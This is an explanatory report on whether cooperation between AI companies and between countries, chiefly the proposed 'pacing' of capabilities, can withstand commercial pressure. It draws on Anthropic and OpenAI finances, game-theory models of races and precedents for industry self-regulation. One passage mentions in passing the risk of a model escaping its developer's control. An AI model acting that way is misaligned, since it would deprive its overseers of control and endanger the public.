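# Can cooperation on AI, between companies and between countries, be reconciled with commercial incentives?

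## What has been promised, and how much money is at stake?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have long warned the public that AI could do great harm, and have promised to handle it with more than profit in mind. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises to act in ways that no law requires. The companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year and have committed to spending hundreds of billions, so many people doubt that the promises can last.

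A single company can promise to put its mission before profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law requires directors to "balance" this purpose against the stockholders' financial interests, but not to put it first.

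Rivals can also promise to cooperate with one another. On 12 September 2026, leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed "pacing" within nine hours, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Governments can make promises to each other too. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that they would work together on the risks of frontier AI.

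### Who pays for caution

Testing a model for dangerous abilities uses staff and computing power that could have gone into the product. Holding the model back for three months gives customers that time to try a competitor's. The company bears all of that cost, but most of the people a safer model protects are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than any one insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026). A company can lose no more than it owns, and any damage beyond that falls on other people. So managers who counted only the company's losses would spend less on prevention than the public would want.

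Between rivals this becomes the free rider problem, in which a party benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Suppose four companies agree to slow down and three of them do. The fourth gets much of the added safety, and it also gets the customers who want the newest model. Each of the four can see this in advance. Their doubts about each other are enough to make such an agreement fail, even if none of them is greedy or dishonest (economists have formal models of this).

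The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access, but will not limit the pace of its frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If he is right on both counts, Anthropic, the most prominent corporate advocate of slowing down, has told investors why it can't slow down first.

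Governments face the same problem, and no court has authority over them. A country that restrains its companies gives up income and perhaps military advantage, both of which may go to countries that don't. In the essay that prompted the September endorsements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

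### The money

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, meaning that its running costs exceeded its revenue, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blames the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than in its multi-year deals. That computing power cost $5 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and matching employees' donations added $2 billion in non-cash charges. At the end of September, Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion in future spending, most of it for computing power and infrastructure.

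OpenAI has made no public filing of this sort, so its figures come from investor briefings and documents that journalists have seen. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times its level a year earlier, and the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI therefore spent about two dollars for each dollar it earned. The true gap is probably wider, because "adjusted" figures leave some costs out. For the second quarter, the adjusted loss was $10.1 billion, but the loss was $12.3 billion when staff pay in stock was included, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

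No OpenAI figure for future spending is directly comparable to Anthropic's $895 billion. The closest is a newsletter's tally of signed computing contracts, in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The tally is rough because it takes contracts at face value and leaves out data centre leases. According to the newsletter, Anthropic's 10 November filing, which includes commitments signed after September, puts the company's total at about $900.9 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation in which OpenAI told prospective partners it planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. That is a projection that OpenAI could revise, and its public target in February was around $600 billion.

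| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |
| Signed computing contracts (AIStockWire's tally) | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Widest figure for future spending | $900.9 billion (committed, filing of 10 November) | $856 billion (projected to 2030) |

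The revenue rows somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

### Why fixed commitments make a slowdown expensive

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it, though it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its customers have promised little in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic says that to meet its commitments it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

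According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due by the end of September 2027. That is about $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Roughly another $378 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or about $29 billion a quarter. If revenue keeps growing at close to its recent rate (47% in the last quarter), Anthropic can pay this comfortably. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, the commitments would take all of it, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses.

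A pause of a few months would not necessarily ruin the company. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of payments at the first year's rate. About $213.8 billion of the $895 billion carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as a partner finding financing (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). Anthropic could probably also use at least some of the computing power it bought for training new models to serve customers of the old ones.

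The larger cost would be to the company's growth and its value to investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook quoted by MarketWatch, estimated that Anthropic's value could drop by $150 billion, from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion, if it spends more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue fails to keep up.

OpenAI has less financial slack. By Stan's account, it expects to spend $278 billion more than it brings in between 2026 and 2030. Its plan has revenue rising almost tenfold, from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and investors and partners have to believe in that growth to keep funding it. Suppliers depend on it too. AIStockWire attributes all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in such contracts to OpenAI. It is mostly unknown whether OpenAI could cancel its contracts, since no public document gives the cancellation terms for $688 billion of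 them.

The cost of a slowdown also depends heavily on who else slows down. Dina cites Bloomberg reporting that OpenAI's revenue jumped by almost half in the third quarter because of new models, steep price cuts and a push into AI agents. A company that withheld its new models while a rival did this would lose customers to that rival. If every leading company held back together, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and the companies' growth would mainly be delayed. Berkowitz calls this a trade "between historic riches and slightly less historic riches". The debts therefore make a slowdown much more costly for a company acting alone, but only somewhat more costly if its rivals slow down too.

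### Four tests for a promise

With this much money pulling the other way, the sincerity of whoever makes a promise is a poor guide to whether it will hold. Four tests do better:

- Is the promise specific, so that people can agree on what would break it?
- Can outsiders check whether the company or government is keeping it?
- Does breaking it cost anything?
- Did those who made it keep it when keeping it was expensive?

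The last is the most informative and takes the longest to apply, because a promise that has never cost anything hasn't been tried.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising in the company's chatbot "unsettling" and said it would be a "last resort". OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The promise was vague, since Altman never defined a last resort. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it had run out of other options, though with losses of $10 billion a quarter OpenAI could argue that it had. The change angered users and prompted a set of mocking commercials from Anthropic. OpenAI set the promise aside for a fairly small sum. By August the ad business was on track to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of the $50 billion annual rate that OpenAI reported for its total revenue at the end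 of September.

Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is far more specific. It has also cost the company something. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has fought the label in court, winning in August and losing on appeal in September, and it warns investors that the dispute may drive customers away. The refusal does less well on the other two tests. Outsiders can't easily see how a military customer uses a model, and the only obvious penalty for giving in would have been damage to Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic could also afford the cost of refusing, since its revenue grew several-fold during the dispute.

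### What might make the promises hold

Some people expect markets to do much to make AI safer. On this view, customers avoid AI they can't trust, and a careful company can win staff, sales and reputation, which pushes its rivals to raise their own standards. Supporters call this a race to the top. "Safety is how trust is earned", said Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at a White House meeting that Basu describes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Anthropic talks about danger more than most of its rivals and now earns more than OpenAI, which supports this view. But Landymore attributes Anthropic's strength with corporate customers to its coding tools. A business that buys a coding tool is paying for reliability in its own work and has little reason to pay extra to reduce the risk of a disaster that would hit everybody.

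Others hold that only law can secure safety, because only law binds companies that would otherwise free-ride on others' restraint. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a compulsory pause. Amodei signed a one-page White House accord that relies on the companies to police themselves, but called it only "a start". Critics of this position worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call for government action would look like an attempt at regulatory capture. Although the dare is a fair test of sincerity, it is a poor test of whether the companies need a law, because even a sincere company might refuse to go first if its rivals could free-ride.

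National law doesn't bind foreign competitors, so a third group argues that markets and law will not suffice without an international agreement. Amodei's limit on pacing supports this view, because a country with a lead of a few months can slow down for only a few months without falling behind, and anything longer needs the other side's consent.

Sacks and those who agree with him think restraint would do harm, because adversaries without such qualms would catch up. Delay also postpones any good the technology can do, and Trump has vowed not to "stifle" something he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. How much weight these objections deserve depends on how dangerous the next models are and on whether China would slow down if the United States did. The worry about losing a lead is a strong argument against slowing down unilaterally, but a much weaker one against an agreement that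 binds both sides and that each can check.

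## When does competition defeat cooperation, and when can cooperation hold?

How much a company loses by being cautious depends on what its rivals do, and the same is true for each rival. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, helps to show when restraint breaks down and what would prevent that. One simple game illustrates most of the argument.

Two companies are each developing a new model. Without knowing the other's decision, each decides whether to be careful or to cut safety work and finish sooner. The table shows each company's expected profit in arbitrary units.

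| | The rival is careful | The rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 3 each | 0 for the company, 5 for the rival |
| The company cuts safety | 5 for the company, 0 for the rival | 1 each |

If the rival is careful, the company earns 5 by cutting and 3 by being careful. If the rival cuts, the company earns 1 by cutting and 0 by being careful. Cutting is better in both cases, and the rival can reason the same way, so both cut and earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help here, even when the other side believes them, because a company gains most from cutting when it is sure its rival will be careful.

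### Changing the payoffs

Now suppose a regulator catches and fines every company that cuts safety. With a fine of 2.5, a company that cuts safety while its rival is careful earns 2.5, less than the 3 it would earn by being careful too. If both cut, each loses 1.5. Being careful is then the best choice whatever the rival does, as it is with any fine above 2. A fine of 1.5 is too small, because a company with a careful rival still earns 3.5 by cutting. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the fine has to be above 4.

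When the fine is large enough, nobody pays it, and both companies earn 3 where they used to earn 1.

Suppose instead that there is no fine, but a disaster caused by one company's haste would badly hurt that company too, so that its payoff from cutting alone falls from 5 to 2. A company that expects its rival to be careful now prefers to be careful (3 against 2), but one that expects its rival to cut still prefers to cut (1 against 0). Both being careful and both cutting are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing only its own choice. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care earns it 3p on average and cutting earns it 2p + (1 − p), so it should be careful if p is above one half. The choice now depends on trust, so a believable promise to be careful can help.

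*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds the same two cases in a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The country that builds it first gets a prize worth A, and the other gets B. If either hurries, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that stays cautious while the other hurries has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. Hurrying against a cautious rival therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they have a problem of trust. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, hurrying adds 0.25 × 8 = 2, so joint caution is stable only if both countries put c above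 2.

It is hard to tell which of the two games companies are in from what their leaders say. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers fit either game, since each company would rather that all of them take care than that all of them cut corners. The games differ in whether a company would keep pausing once it was sure its rivals had paused, and an interview can't settle that.

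In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each factor corresponds to a number in the game.

| Factor | In the worked game | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A higher p | Openness about plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | More than 3 each when both are careful | Customers who pay more for safe products |
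| Low exposure | More than 0 for a company that is careful alone | Customers who stay with a careful company that is late |
| Low advantage | Less than 5 for cutting alone | Fines, and liability for accidents |
| Shared downside | Less than 1 each when both cut | Fines on both, or better knowledge of the danger |

Strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. In the trust game, a company does better by being careful only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will be careful too. If loyal customers raised the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.5, that threshold would fall to 33%.

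Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to change these numbers: correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, doing research together, opening development to oversight, and rewarding high standards or penalising low ones. They think other industries where speed matters, such as pharmaceuticals, avoid a race to the bottom mainly because regulators, courts and customers penalise companies for safety failures. AI companies are penalised for fewer of their failures. The companies may also disagree about the danger. If one company's leaders think the risk is small, they will see a prisoner's dilemma, in which they do better by not cooperating whatever their rivals do. A more worried rival would cooperate if it trusted the others to do the same, but it has good reason not to trust that company.

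### Playing the game again and again

Companies face this choice more than once. Suppose the original game, where the only company to cut safety earns 5, repeats every three months with no fixed end. Each company is careful until it finds out that the other has cut safety, and then cuts safety for ever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Whether the threat works depends on two numbers. The first is the discount factor d, the value today of a unit of profit in the next round. At d = 0.9, a company values 1 unit of profit next round as much as 0.9 now. The second is k, the number of rounds a company can cheat before its rival finds out.

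A company that stays careful earns 3 a round for ever, which is worth 3/(1 − d) today. A cheat earns 5 a round for k rounds and 1 a round after that, which is worth (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or

dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If cheating is discovered after k rounds, dᵏ is the value, when the cheating starts, of a unit of profit earned at discovery. Cooperation can last if dᵏ is at least 0.5. If discovery takes one round, d must be at least 0.5, which nearly any solvent company would meet. If it takes four rounds (a year), d must be at least about 0.84, and if it takes twelve, about 0.94. Quick detection matters because the cheat earns 5 for fewer rounds and the long run of rounds earning 1 starts sooner.

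The discount factor, d, also has to include the chance that there is no next round. Suppose the race has a 20% chance each quarter of ending for some outside reason, after which neither company earns anything more from it. Even a perfectly patient company then has a d of 0.8. With a lag of four rounds, dᵏ is 0.41, and cooperation fails.

The threat stops working if a company expects to win for good. If cheating gives it a lead that no rival can close, it keeps earning 5 a round after its rival finds out, which is better than 3 a round at every value of d. Detection then helps only if it comes before the lead becomes permanent. Askell and colleagues note that if AI advances very fast, developing it may be more like a single game than a repeated one, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, play ends when one country gets AGI. Cooperation can last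 in this game if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if, before it does, both countries do better when both are cautious than when both rush. Companies that believe the decisive system is a year or two away therefore have much less reason to cooperate than companies that expect to compete for decades.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a richer model, in which two profit-seeking firms continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at its own fixed pace. Once the leading firm's technology outruns safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, the firms can't keep to the pace of safety knowledge, however quickly each sees what the other is doing. If the risk is high enough, they can sustain this pacing even when each sees the other's actions only after a long delay. In between,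 pacing lasts only if the delay is short, because a firm that races in secret keeps the lead it builds up. If safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, a six-month delay gives the firm that cheats a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking models before their release.

Quick detection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the repeated game, if two companies each expect the other to cut safety forever, both will do so, however good the monitoring. Better monitoring can even make cooperation harder at first. Fudenberg and Koh show this in *Racing to Ruin*, using a model in which a firm that stops can't start again and can't be sure its rival would ever stop. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait until it has seen the other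 stop, so an arrangement in which both stop early becomes unstable. It becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

### Does it help to know who is ahead?

So far the companies have watched whether rivals keep their word. They may also learn how capable their rivals are, and an early model of AI races suggests that this knowledge can be dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise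 causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The expected loss is ε/n, the added risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. Teams therefore choose s = μ/(en), where the gain and loss balance, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) rises.

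If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the capability gap between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up could win by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap. The leader prevents this by lowering its own safety level to the gap divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. Undercutting the leader is then no longer worth the risk. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

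The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for a few cases:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has a reason to take more risk, while a team that knows nothing can only act on the average odds. More knowledge usually means more danger, but the last row shows an exception. Where enmity is low and skill counts for little, knowing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

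The teams in the model race once, for a single prize, and can neither make agreements nor punish anyone for breaking them, so this result doesn't show that AI companies should hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust and so of agreements. Without an agreement, progress data mostly show a trailing company how close it is and the leader how small its lead is, but under an agreement the same data can reveal cheating. These two uses are hard to separate in an agreement on pacing, because the companies have promised to limit progress itself. An outside assessor could partly solve this by seeing the detailed figures and announcing only whether each company is within the agreed limit.

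Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own AI model and can publish proof of it. The warning helps others prepare their defences, but a competitor may also infer that the company is ahead and speed up. Companies with the most valuable leads therefore warn least often. Paying companies to publish warnings can produce more warnings, but it can also make a rival more likely to accelerate after each one. Still, if a company's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the overall risk in Ding's model, despite the acceleration. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one makes a rival less likely to accelerate after each public warning. These results support choosing carefully who receives safety information, but they only weakly support withholding it altogether.

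Publishing how a new capability works is different from publishing how far ahead a company is. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), if all companies publish their findings immediately, they slow down to the pace they would have agreed on, because none can get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Few companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would give away their lead anyway.

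### How well the models hold up

Most of the work since 2025 is further modelling, which can show what follows from an assumption but not whether the assumption is true. Gan models a race between three companies, from the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Based on a published scenario, Gan assumes that racing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Because these results depend on the scenario's assumptions, they are not forecasts.

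The comparisons in Gan's model are more useful than the totals. If one company alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%. Gan also separates two reasons for racing. Companies are competing for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% when the starting assumption is a 25% chance of catastrophe. Commercial rivalry is a large part of the problem in both cases, but a company with no rivals would still go too fast if others bore most of the harm.

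The number of companies matters too. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, presumably because losing to a rival would be even worse.

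Competition can delay releases as well as rush them. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms release products too early when being first brings a big advantage, but may also hold back so that rivals discover the problems at their own expense. The conclusions of all these models therefore depend on whether being first in AI brings a lasting advantage, and Askell and colleagues accept that it may not.

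The best evidence on actual behaviour is a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of people raced each other, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased their own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

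Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general attitude to risk. The researchers had planned both comparisons in advance and had expected both to show effects. In further analysis, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and this result held up well across different analyses. The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. That effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete analyses.

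People do seem to answer haste with haste, as a grim trigger requires. That makes the threat of retaliation believable, but it also means that one company's lapse could set off the rest. The players' indifference to a higher risk suggests that better knowledge of the danger may not turn the dilemma into a problem of trust. But each player risked only a private setback, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a disaster that hit both players. Language models can't easily stand in for people either. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same race with leading models and found that they followed more extreme policies than humans do.

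### The race to the top

Competition can also raise standards, as Amodei has long argued. His main evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry.

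In the worked game, this works like a fine that recruits and customers impose. Suppose that whenever one company is careful and the other isn't, staff and business worth m move from the careless company to the careful one. Cutting alone then earns 5 − m, and being careful alone earns m. If m is above 2, care is the best choice whatever the rival does, just as it was with the regulator's fine. If m is between 1 and 2, one company does best by being careful and the other by cutting. A safety-minded company can therefore do well without changing what its rival does, so its commercial success alone is poor evidence of a race to the top.

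The size of m depends on what people can see. A business customer can tell whether a model writes working code, invents facts or leaks data, and it will pay for improvement because it bears the cost of the failures. It can't easily tell how likely a model is to escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. Askell and colleagues compare the buyers of advanced AI to airline passengers, who can't judge the software that flies the plane. Waiting to see which systems fail doesn't help buyers if the first failure is a catastrophe. Market pressure should therefore work fairly well for improving everyday reliability but badly for preventing rare disasters.

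Recruits are a better channel of influence. Researchers understand the technology, hear what happens inside companies and are hard to replace. But the account of their influence comes from the head of a company that it makes look good, and a rival can show interest in a practice without adopting it. Stronger evidence would be rivals adopting the practice and keeping it when it delayed a product. The mechanism is most believable for easy and visible practices, such as publishing a safety policy, and least believable for withholding a profitable model.

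Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The size of this effect is hard to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model so that defenders could fix them first. Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its own programme of restricted access for cybersecurity work. As Ding points out, that programme had existed since February, and public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement affected OpenAI's timing. The effect is clearer in another case. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

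Nobody can tell whether Anthropic's lead has made AI safer overall, because nobody knows how fast its rivals would have moved without it. Amodei believes the company's record supports its strategy of a race to the top, but he no longer relies on that strategy alone and now proposes laws that would include limits on the speed of development. Companies would not need such laws if the race to the top could control that speed.

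## Did self-regulation work in other industries?

The models suggest that restraint lasts when companies notice cheating quickly and the cheat loses more than it gains. Several industries have tried to arrange this through self-regulation, in which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Four such efforts had very different results. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments. American chemical companies adopted a shared code of conduct after the Bhopal disaster, and nuclear operators began inspecting one another after the accident at Three Mile Island. More recently, companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

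### Asilomar: a pause among scientists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria.

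About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Precautions for riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

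No breach of the pause ever came to light, although nobody inspected laboratories and the letter set no penalty. The pause was easy to keep. It lasted only seven months, and the letter listed the particular experiments it covered, so everyone could tell what would count as a breach. Few laboratories had the skills to do those experiments, and the people who ran those laboratories mostly knew one another. A scientist also gains little from an experiment without publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

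Public funders then helped enforce the rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976 based on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines set requirements for containment and review, and call for a biosafety committee at each research institution, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A university that ignored them could lose its grants. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding because he treated two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the necessary approval.

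Companies were hardly involved in 1974, when the technique was about a year old and had no products. Few company scientists went to Asilomar. But in November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the technique, which two of the letter's signatories had invented. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again. Private companies that took no federal money never had to follow the guidelines, although many said they did. Congress considered several bills that would have covered these companies but passed none.

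No recombinant organism has caused the kind of outbreak the scientists feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s. The pause did little to prevent an outbreak, because the danger was smaller than it had seemed. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can stop work together for a few months, but weak evidence that companies would accept a pause that cost them billions of dollars.

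### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Industry polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company's failings also hurt its more careful competitors. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

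The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

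Each company assessed its own progress once a year. Its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit competition, also restricts how they may punish one another.

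#### Did members pollute less?

American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, which makes Responsible Care unusually easy to study. King and Lenox used reports from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its part of the industry. They then tracked how each company's score changed from year to year.

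Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study is therefore strong evidence that members didn't improve faster, and weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

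The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing outside attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

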